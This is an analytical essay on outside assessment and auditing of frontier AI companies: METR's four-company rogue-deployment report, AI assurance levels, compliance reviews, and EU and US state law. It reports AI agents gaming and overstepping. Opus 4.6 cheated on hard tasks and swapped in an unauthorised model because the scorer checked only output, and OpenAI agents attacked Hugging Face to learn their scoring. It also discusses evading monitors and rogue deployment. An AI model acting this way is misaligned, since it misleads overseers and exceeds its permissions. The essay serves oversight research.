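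Wider access can also reveal that a company left out something it knew. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft of the August report misrepresented or omitted anything. The review described the section it covered as largely faithful, but criticised one part as more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an especially informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A model reviewing its own developer is hardly independent, but an outsider who receives only selected documents could not have compared the report with the full record, though embedded assessors might be able to.

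The reviews are worth having despite these limits. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a mistaken belief about its own training and a miscounted survey, and Redwood's led OpenAI to publish facts it had left out. These changes improved what the companies knew and what the public could read, without anyone having to expose a lie. Reviews also make lying harder. A company that leaves an awkward fact out of a report can claim that it didn't seem important, but it can't use that excuse for a false written answer to a direct question, especially if its employees can read the answer.

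The reviews have also faced only easy cases so far, because METR thought the models were too weak to be very dangerous. It did not grade any issue as critical. It came closest on automated research, where, without evidence from outside the report, it would have demanded much more information and might have graded the issue as critical. By then Opus 4.6 had been available to the public for months. If a reviewer found a critical issue before a launch, the developer would have to delay the product or release it over the reviewer's objection, and so would have a much stronger reason to dispute the finding.

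## Assessments that combine testing and judgement

A reviewer who finds a gap in a developer's argument can usually only ask the developer to fill it. When METR thought that Anthropic had too little evidence of what Claude Opus 4.6 could *not* do, it could only recommend more tests. An assessor that also runs tests can fill some of the gaps itself. METR tried this for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 by testing internal models from four companies, collecting facts from each and reaching its own conclusion about the risk.

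### Four companies in one month

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside a developer could start a *rogue deployment*, which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and had four stages:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was.
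2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve or block it.

The fourth stage was better than METR's earlier arrangements, some of which required it to submit reports for approval. It was also better than the arrangement a month later, when METR needed approval from OpenAI's staff for its account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

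METR assessed whole companies instead of single models because an agent's chance of misbehaving without being caught or stopped depends as much on the company's permissions and monitoring as on the model. It designed the exercise to run periodically instead of at each launch because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or may never sell it.

### Means, motive and opportunity

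METR sorted its evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. *Means* covers what harmful actions agents could take, *motive* covers whether they might attempt them, and *opportunity* covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment needs all three, so in principle a company could argue that it is safe by showing that one is missing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), which takes the scheme from METR, advises developers to argue on all three anyway, in case new evidence undermines one argument.

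| | What METR measured | What the companies reported | What METR found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | Results on six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenges | How they use agents internally | Agents are strong at engineering where progress is cheap to check, and much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent |
| Motive | Cheating on METR's tasks | Incidents, some disclosed privately; incentives in training; their own attempts to provoke misbehaviour | Agents routinely deceive or overstep their instructions to finish hard tasks |
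| Opportunity | Performance without written reasoning on four benchmarks; a three-week test inside Anthropic | Model architecture, how they train reasoning, and how they monitor agents | Monitors catch many harmful actions, but vary in quality |

METR's own work is the main source of evidence on means. On MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's progress report, agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. They did far worse when they couldn't try something, see whether it had worked and try again. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast transcript, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000, and was told to make as much money as possible. It made no money in four runs.

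To assess motive, METR relied heavily on evidence of cheating by models. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. The rates in developers' system cards are much lower because, according to 80,000 Hours, cheating becomes this common only when a task is very hard or impossible. Someone who had read only the system cards could easily have underestimated the problem.

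Setting up unauthorised agents goes far beyond cheating on a task. The argument linking the two is that agents often run short of computing power, and more of it would help them finish their tasks. In one incident, Opus 4.6 was told to use the older model GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had run out of credit. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, then found a free model online and used that instead. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

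This account of motive has held up rather well. Four months after the assessment, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their exercise was scored, which is cheating on a much larger scale. (The attack doesn't fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment neatly, since OpenAI had started the agents itself.)

The evidence on opportunity depends most on information from the companies. Monitors that read a model's reasoning work best if the model has to write its reasoning down. METR concluded from architectural details the companies provided that none of their most capable models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. METR could partly check this by testing how well the models performed without written reasoning. It had no similar way to check the companies' statements that they had not *intentionally* trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic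 and OpenAI have both disclosed accidents that let training rewards depend on private reasoning. After such an accident, a statement like this would still be true but much less reassuring.

METR also tested monitoring from the inside at Anthropic. David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks there, acted in place of a misbehaving model and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors did not see Rein's notes and planning, and would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had read them as they would read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to get past the monitors. An Anthropic employee had initiated the exercise separately from the risk assessment. METR had no equivalent for the other three companies, so its view of their monitoring rests much more on what those companies told it.

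### What METR concluded

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. According to 80,000 Hours, a small deployment could mean enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model, and Rein expected a misaligned model at Anthropic to be caught within days or at most weeks.

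80,000 Hours omits the "plausibly" in its summary and writes that models could do this in pursuit of "their own independent goals". That goes beyond METR's evidence on motive, which was mostly about agents trying too hard to finish, or appear to finish, their assigned work.

The reassuring half of the conclusion depends almost entirely on agents' lack of means. METR thought they had a motive and some opportunity, but lacked the judgement to carry out a long plan under scrutiny. One piece of evidence came from a set of 32 strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, which Rein had compiled. Half were effective and half ineffective, and Anthropic's best internal models scored near chance at telling them apart. This evidence is useful but limited, because a model that sorts exactly 16 of 32 correctly could still have a true success rate as high as about two thirds, at 95% confidence.

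This half also depends on the assumption that a company would notice something was wrong, since it has to do so before it can investigate. METR expected the conclusion to go out of date quickly because more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. The conclusion became public about nine weeks after the assessment ended.

### The weaknesses METR disclosed

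METR wrote that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and explained why in unusual detail.

Any company could leave silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports first, so a company could read its report and withdraw if it disliked the findings, without the public knowing it had taken part. This may be the most serious weakness, because if companies with bad results are more likely to leave, a report on the rest will make the industry look safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened in the pilot, but readers would have no way to tell if it had.

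Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. Several interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without being marked. In the 2025 sabotage review, by contrast, readers could see where Anthropic had cut material from its report.

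METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so a reader who learns that monitoring "varied" can't tell which company's was worst, and that company faces little public pressure to improve it.

Finally, METR needs good working relationships with the companies, and says that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR presumably didn't apply the same filter to flattering claims, so although leaving out claims one can't defend is ordinary good practice, small omissions can add up in the companies' favour.

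METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour makes them easier to use. Also, the companies would not have chosen the main finding, so any influence they had was not enough to secure a wholly favourable assessment.

### One company in place of four

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. As of 5 December, METR's home page lists no second Frontier Risk Report.

METR did publish a deeper study of a single company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the main result was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that much of the increase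 came from the help of AI.

In the same engagement, METR reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and that the public report had understated how much the work was speeding up.

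A different METR team had reviewed another section of the August report two weeks earlier, under much tighter restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Reviewers who see only the report can find a bad argument, but they would have much more trouble finding a well-argued understatement of risk, because they have nothing to compare it with.

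### Should one body do both jobs?

That comparison counts against the view of Buck Shlegeris, who doubts that a project gains much from both producing evidence and analysing it. For example, he sees no particular use in having penetration testers work at the organisation that makes the overall assessment, because the analyst can get the findings they need from the testers' report.

Shlegeris is surely right that the skills differ. METR doesn't review the biological sections of risk reports because it lacks the expertise, and a good biologist may not know how to judge a company's monitoring. Separating testing from judgement also lets specialists check one another. METR put little weight on tests of models' tendencies or on artificial demonstrations of misalignment, while Apollo Research, which runs tests of that kind, might well have given them more weight. When one body chooses the tests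 and decides how much each counts, readers don't see such disagreements.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to combine testing and judgement, with auditors choosing their own measures instead of only validating the company's. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one part of a company carefully and treats the result as a verdict on the whole. For example, a model can pass every test and still be dangerous if nobody monitors what it does inside the company. Someone has to consider the parts together and be able to change the audit's scope when an unexpected problem turns up.

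OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 illustrate the worry. According to Mowshowitz, each of the four organisations has its own focus. This is a sensible use of specialists, but none of them is responsible for drawing an overall conclusion from the four sets of findings.

Brundage and colleagues don't insist that one organisation have every skill, which narrows the disagreement. Where it lacks expertise, they suggest subcontractors or a consortium. Shlegeris's penetration testers could then stay at their own firm and still contribute to the audit. Redwood Research, where Shlegeris works, does both jobs. It reviewed OpenAI's argument about training on private reasoning, and its staff helped to test OpenAI's monitoring and investigate the Hugging Face attack. These were separate projects, so they are consistent with the doubt about combining the jobs in one project, but less consistent with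 the doubt about combining them in one organisation.

It is still disputed whether analysts should be able to order new tests during an analysis. The case for allowing it seems strong, because analysts often discover which fact they need only after working through the argument. A reviewer who cannot order tests has to ask the developer, wait, and trust the answer, or else write that the evidence is missing, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case often did.

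### Who should build the tests

An earlier Oxford memo, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025), divides the work more finely, separating *developing* a test from *conducting* it and *interpreting* the result. It considers four kinds of developer: a government AI institute, an institute working with contracted experts, a third party with a grant, and an AI company.

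The memo sets out a two-step procedure. The first step is to identify who could build the test, given the expertise, money, model access and security clearances it requires. The second is to determine which of these candidates would be fastest and which are independent enough for the danger in question. If the best-qualified candidate has a conflict of interest, a further question is whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work, and how long that would take.

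Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to biological weapons. They assign governments the job of testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, because such a test may require classified information. Studying whether a model helps people use unclassified knowledge requires biologists but no classified information. For these studies, they recommend that governments fund several third parties, and perhaps also require AI companies to build tests that others can verify.

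The memo gives some support to both sides. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a third party that depends on continued demand from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable results, and a separate analyst could catch some of these. But they point out that interpreting a result can require extensive knowledge of how the test was built. For example, an analyst who received only METR's headline time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would not know how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

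Their question about verification is the most useful one for deciding how to divide the work. If a separate analyst can check a test from its documents and records, it matters less who built and ran it, and specialists can work separately. If the result depends on many small, unrecorded decisions, the analyst should be close to the testing. Rein's three weeks at Anthropic are closer to the second case.

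### When assessors judge their own evidence

People who make a test know its faults best, and METR has been frank about some of the faults in its own tests. But test makers also have reasons to overrate a test, since they have spent months on it, they chose it because they thought it mattered, and people naturally build arguments around what they have measured. Rein's list of strategies raises a subtler version of this problem. If Rein misjudged which strategies would work, the models would have scored badly for disagreeing with a faulty answer key, and METR would have been too reassured.

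A second reader can catch mistakes that a test's designer missed, as METR did with the vague answer options in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result that METR doesn't have in its own tests, but designers without such an interest can make the same mistake.

A body that both tests models and judges a developer's argument can also make weaknesses in that argument matter less. METR accepted the conclusion about automated research in Anthropic's February report partly because of its own tests. Readers learned more about the size of the risk as a result, but Anthropic also got agreement on a conclusion it had not adequately defended.

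In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who led the Frontier Risk Report with Hjalmar Wijk, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify and that the field most needs much more concrete evidence. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes assessments designed to verify or falsify developers' claims. The two approaches can coexist, but Cotra's gives assessors more freedom to decide what to look for, which makes it more important that others can check the results.

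Cotra therefore wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would have to trust that METR isn't lying about what it saw, but they could check its judgement by drawing their own conclusions from the evidence. They could also tell a competent assessor from a careless or overly friendly one. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this in the Hugging Face investigation, though it did not publish the prompts it gave to its AI readers.

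Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion is most valuable. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found that the report "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and conceded that the redactions made its work harder to check.

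The reason McCandlish gave for withholding details of what is driving the speed-up was that they are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason not to show them to a second assessor, bound by the same confidentiality as METR, who could say publicly whether METR had interpreted them correctly.

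## Auditors who check a company against a standard

An auditor works from a rule that defines how low a risk must be to be acceptable. METR had no such rule, though it could still conclude that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

An audit needs four things: a *subject*, such as the models a company released last year; *criteria*, such as a law or the company's own published policy; *evidence* from records, interviews or the auditor's own tests; and an *opinion* on whether the subject meets the criteria, written for someone who will rely on it but cannot check it. When an accounting firm audits a listed company, the subject is the annual accounts and the criteria are accounting rules. The evidence includes bank letters confirming the company's balances, and the opinion is for shareholders. In AI audits, the criteria are usually the weakest of the four parts.

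Someone who relies on an opinion without checking it needs to know how much work went into it. Accountants indicate this by the type of job they accept and how they word their conclusion.

An ordinary audit of annual accounts gives *reasonable assurance*. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong opinion unlikely, then states positively that the accounts are right in all material respects. "Material" means important enough to change a reader's decision. This assurance is high but never absolute, because auditors examine samples and a well-organised fraud can go undetected.

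A review, which companies often commission for half-year accounts, gives only *limited assurance*. The accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, then reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because an accountant who examines little is unlikely to notice many problems.

In *agreed-upon procedures*, the client lists the checks it wants, such as counting the machines in a warehouse, and the accountant reports what each check found. The accountant gives no opinion, so readers draw their own conclusions.

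### Nineteen releases out of twenty

Suppose an AI company's policy requires a safety test before every release. An auditor picks 20 of last year's releases at random and looks for a test record dated before each one. One of the 20 has no such record.

The policy requires testing for every release, so a single untested release breaches it. How an accountant would report the breach depends on the job. Under agreed-upon procedures, the accountant would report only the count. In a review, the accountant could no longer write that nothing had come up, and would have to describe the exception. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would have to investigate further before signing, because one failure in a sample of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 22%, at 95% confidence. If the company made 200 releases, around 40 of them might have gone out untested.

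Even if every release in the sample had been tested, the auditor could not have been sure that all 200 had. If exactly one of the 200 lacked a test, a random sample of 20 would miss it nine times out of ten. One missing invoice rarely matters in a set of accounts, but the one untested release could be the most capable model the company has ever built. An auditor of an AI company should therefore probably check every major release and sample only the minor ones.

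The auditor also hasn't learned whether the 19 tests were any good. Each might have consisted of ten chemistry questions that the model refused to answer, and that would count as a safety test under the policy. The untested release might have been a harmless change to a menu. A company that runs demanding tests on 19 of 20 releases is probably safer than one that runs weak tests on all 20. To find out which kind of company this is, somebody has to judge the tests themselves, or the policy has to specify what a test must measure and how hard the testers must try.

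Finally, the count depends on honest records. If an employee wrote a backdated record of the missing test, an auditor who only reads records would count 20.

### Four levels of assurance for frontier AI

The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose differ mainly in how much the auditor accepts from the company without checking. A level describes the auditor's confidence rather than the company's performance, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

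| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration | Feasible when (estimate from January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system, by querying several versions of it; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | A few weeks to a few months | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's wider practices; samples of training and test logs, release decisions and past incidents; staff from several departments | That the parts left out resemble the parts sampled, and that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Months at least | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
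| AAL-3, high | Potentially everything the company does, with full access to its models and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus the computing hardware itself, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, by several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new way of evading the checks | Continuous | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

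The levels differ, for example, in how likely an auditor is to catch a backdated test record. An AAL-1 auditor would notice a missing record but would probably accept a false one. An AAL-2 auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and interviews the people who ran them. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but it might miss a forgery that several employees backed up. An AAL-3 auditor follows major decisions as the company makes them and tracks its use of computing power, so it should be apparent if a recorded test used none. An AAL-4 auditor also inspects the machines, in case the company has falsified the computing records too.

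Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-3 to catch most concealment, but think a very sceptical party still shouldn't rely on it when the stakes are very high. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out significant deception. They borrowed the idea for AAL-4 from the verification of arms control treaties, because the auditing literature has no settled notion of "very high" assurance. They have in mind uses like checking an agreement between the United States and China.

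They call AAL-4 infeasible at present and AAL-3 at least very difficult. If they are right, no outside assessor can yet promise a government that a developer isn't lying to it. Their dates for reaching both levels assume that serious investment begins soon. For now they recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these figures very uncertain.

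Calling AAL-1 work an "audit" is also generous, as Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not qualify as one under some standards in other fields. Their sample conclusion for this level, that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" of a certain ability, is worded negatively, like the conclusion of an accountant's review.

Since then, METR's 11-week study of Anthropic has probably come closest to AAL-2. It had the length, internal data and staff interviews that AAL-2 requires, but it covered the acceleration of research, not the company's safety practices as a whole.

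That case points to a weakness in the scale, which combines in a single level how much of a company the auditor examines, how deeply, and how suspiciously. David Rein's three weeks of attacking Anthropic's monitoring were short and narrow, like an AAL-1 audit, but he had deeper access than that level provides. Labelling the work AAL-1 would lead readers to underrate what he learned about the monitors, while AAL-2 would suggest that someone had learned more about the rest of the company than anyone had. Brundage and colleagues partly deal with this by asking every audit report to state its scope alongside its level, and a level reported without a scope is not worth relying on.

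Audit conclusions also go out of date. A company can change a filter's settings or connect a model to a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguards, and to lapse or drop a grade when one changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger this, and AI companies update their products far more often than aircraft makers do.

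### Checking a company against its own framework

The criteria most readily available to auditors are those that developers wrote for themselves. By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, a proposal led by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such checks. The GovAI team prefers "review" to "audit" because the exercise is voluntary and "audit" usually implies a more formal process and more assurance.

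No existing kind of firm has all the skills for this work. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long experience of compliance work and of keeping clients' secrets, but know little about frontier AI. The GovAI team rates METR and Apollo Research high on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews. It also considers consultancies, security firms, law firms and specialist AI audit firms, the last of which mostly check products built on frontier models. Law firms are good at interviewing staff and can offer legal privilege, which protects findings from disclosure in court, though this may appeal to the company more than to the public. The team prefers a partnership, typically an accounting firm with an evaluator as its subcontractor.

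Reviewers could draw on four kinds of source. At the invented company, *structural* sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, would show that the testing policy exists and who is responsible for it. *Procedural* sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, would include the 19 test records. *Operational* sources, such as interviews, meetings and following one piece of work from start to finish, might explain what happened to the twentieth. *Technical* sources, such as system logs and the models themselves, would let the reviewer run a test again.

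Someone also has to turn the framework's prose into questions with answers. The reviewer can grade each commitment as written, which is cheap but leaves a lot to interpretation. The alternative is to list specific controls under each commitment and check whether each is in place. For instance, if the aim is that the safety argument for a model stays accurate after release, the controls might include two named employees who watch over it, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer can easily verify all of these, and all of them could be in place while the safety argument goes stale. (The team also describes grading the maturity of a company's processes on a five-step scale, but thinks this goes beyond what a compliance review needs.)

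The proposal combines the options into three packages, which companies can mix:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluator | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What they examine | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, plus staff interviews | All four kinds of source |
| How they judge | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
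| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What key stakeholders receive privately | Nothing further | A summary report | Detailed results |
| What follows a breach | No delay to any work | The company delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | The same, for a wider set of key areas |
| When | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

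The GovAI team thinks that leading developers could manage either of the first two packages in a first review. The minimalist one seems to me hardly worth having. An accounting firm would compare some charts and minutes with vague promises, and the company would then announce that a review had taken place. Outsiders would learn almost nothing, and many would mistake the announcement for approval. If a company has to cut something, it should reduce the depth of the review before it reduces disclosure, because published findings at least let readers see that a review was thin.

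The timing of a review affects how people behave. The proposal cites research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, but warns that staff may follow the rules only around review time. It also describes reviews triggered by an event, such as a planned release, which would make staff most careful just when the risk is rising. Companies are likely to resist such reviews because a bad result could delay the product, though a useful review would sometimes cause such a delay.

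### What the laws require

The EU's code calls for evaluators, Illinois calls for an auditor, and California and New York require neither.

| | Outside role required | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Evaluators who test models | AI Act rules on these models since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, Transparency in Frontier AI Act | None | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
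| New York, amended RAISE Act | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | Auditor who checks compliance every year | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may follow the EU's code or show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, developers that sign the code must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as an existing safe one, or if it has made reasonable efforts and could not secure an evaluator (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the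 model's reasoning text, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaching conclusions free from its control. It also requires test results to be accurate within the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible.

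Appendix 3.5 requires new evidence from the evaluators, not an opinion on whether the company kept to the code. The European Commission's AI Office can investigate compliance itself, and signatories must be ready to give it a detailed account of their evaluations and results. The second exemption could become a loophole, since good evaluators are scarce and a developer that offers too little time or access may find that nobody suitable accepts. Much will depend on whether such an offer counts as a reasonable effort.

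Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies the audit rule to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that later meets these criteria has 90 days to retain an auditor. The Act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, so it leaves out dangers such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

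The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. The framework must address ten topics, including how the developer secures unreleased model weights and how it sets the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. But the developer chooses the thresholds, so the auditor has no clear basis for objecting to one that is absurdly high.

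Auditors may have to go further than the legislators intended, because the same section forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an audit of compliance with the section presumably covers those statements too. If a company has claimed in a published report that its risk is very low, the auditor can hardly decide whether the claim is misleading without weighing the evidence, which is an evidence analyst's job. But the Act excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, so auditors may check only that somebody at the company had grounds for the claim.

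The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also explain the auditor's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. In the invented case, an auditor could well find that testing 19 of 20 releases amounted to substantial compliance, and report one deviation. The state's attorney general could still seek a penalty, because the Act separately penalises any developer that fails to comply with its own framework. Companies will therefore have a reason to argue that deviations are immaterial and to promise less in their frameworks.

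The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The Act doesn't mention querying models or interviewing staff, though assessing internal controls in detail would be hard without interviews. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to a redacted version. Brundage and colleagues would sometimes give regulators the full text. The Illinois rule seems too protective, since the Act already exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom-of-information requests.

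The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, the first fine would cost a company no more than the audit. Few large developers would want the publicity of a fine, but the Act doesn't require an AAL-2 audit, and the fine gives them little reason to buy a thorough audit instead of a cheap one.

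The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three state laws very similar apart from the audit requirement. All three require large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, and send officials their assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical incidents. Another firm, Cooley (2026), confirms that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of compliance. Only California's law is in effect in December 2026. New York's amended law and the Illinois Act start later, on the same date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

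A large developer that signs the EU code and does business in Illinois will need evaluators for the code and an auditor for the Illinois law. Neither text expressly requires an outsider to judge whether the developer's overall conclusion about risk follows from its evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report.

### The box-ticking objection

The trade group Chamber of Progress fought the Illinois bill, calling its audit rules "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The complaint about standards is serious, because the Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", yet Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria detailed enough to audit against.

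Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk-management standards for AI date from before frontier AI and address systems built for narrow tasks. The Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes outside assessments inconsistent. AISI has written that the science is too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

An auditor without good criteria will tend to check what is easy to check, such as whether a document exists or a meeting took place. Companies then get better at producing documents and holding meetings. Standards bodies take years to revise a standard, while AI can change within months, so the criteria may address outdated risks. Customers may also mistake a passed audit for proof that a company's models are safe.

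The problem is worse when companies write the criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that new laws increasingly use companies' safety frameworks to hold them accountable, and ask what each framework commits the company to do. The frameworks sometimes commit companies to very little. The GovAI team cites a line in which Anthropic says that it "may" seek outside experts' views before a final decision, which no auditor could find it had breached. The team suggests replacing such lines with conditional promises, which state what the company will do if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Under the Illinois Act, a developer must publish its reasons for any material change to its framework, so the public would at least see if a company weakened its promises.

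Brundage and colleagues answer the objection partly by saying that auditors should be free to choose their tests and scope. Besides counting the invented company's 19 test records, such an auditor would run a tougher test on some of the same models, which would soon expose a weak safety test. This is a good answer to ritual checking, but if each auditor applies different tests, nobody can compare the results, and companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors can reduce this problem by writing down their questions and pass marks before they see any results. Freedom of method also doesn't change what the contract requires the auditor to determine. In Illinois that is whether the company complied, so an auditor who found the company's tests weak could recommend better ones but might still have to report that it had complied.

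Accreditation is meant to keep incompetent auditors out. The proposed programme has a basic tier, covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity. Academics could train for it and work on audits part-time, which would ease the shortage of qualified people. The Illinois Act calls for "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety, but it names no body to decide who has it. An accreditation programme would provide one. It can't by itself supply the missing criteria for a good audit, because examiners need some idea of those criteria before they can certify auditors.

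Fear of lawsuits could also push competent auditors towards box-ticking. A small firm that publishes a damning opinion about a very rich company might expect to be sued, and a completed checklist is easier to defend in court than the auditor's own judgement. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. They warn against protection so broad that neither the developer nor the auditor is liable when something goes wrong.

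Their most ambitious proposal is a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI equivalent would be a non-profit whose standards need government approval. It would inspect audits, have a second auditor repeat some of them with the same access, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To keep the industry from capturing it, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing.

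Such a body could update its standards faster than a legislature can, which would address the worry about outdated checklists. But it doesn't exist, and creating one with real powers would take new laws. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Agreement should be interpreted carefully, because two auditors who check the same useless items will agree. Reviewing old audit reports whenever a serious fault comes to light would reveal more, because it would show whether the auditor had looked in the right place.

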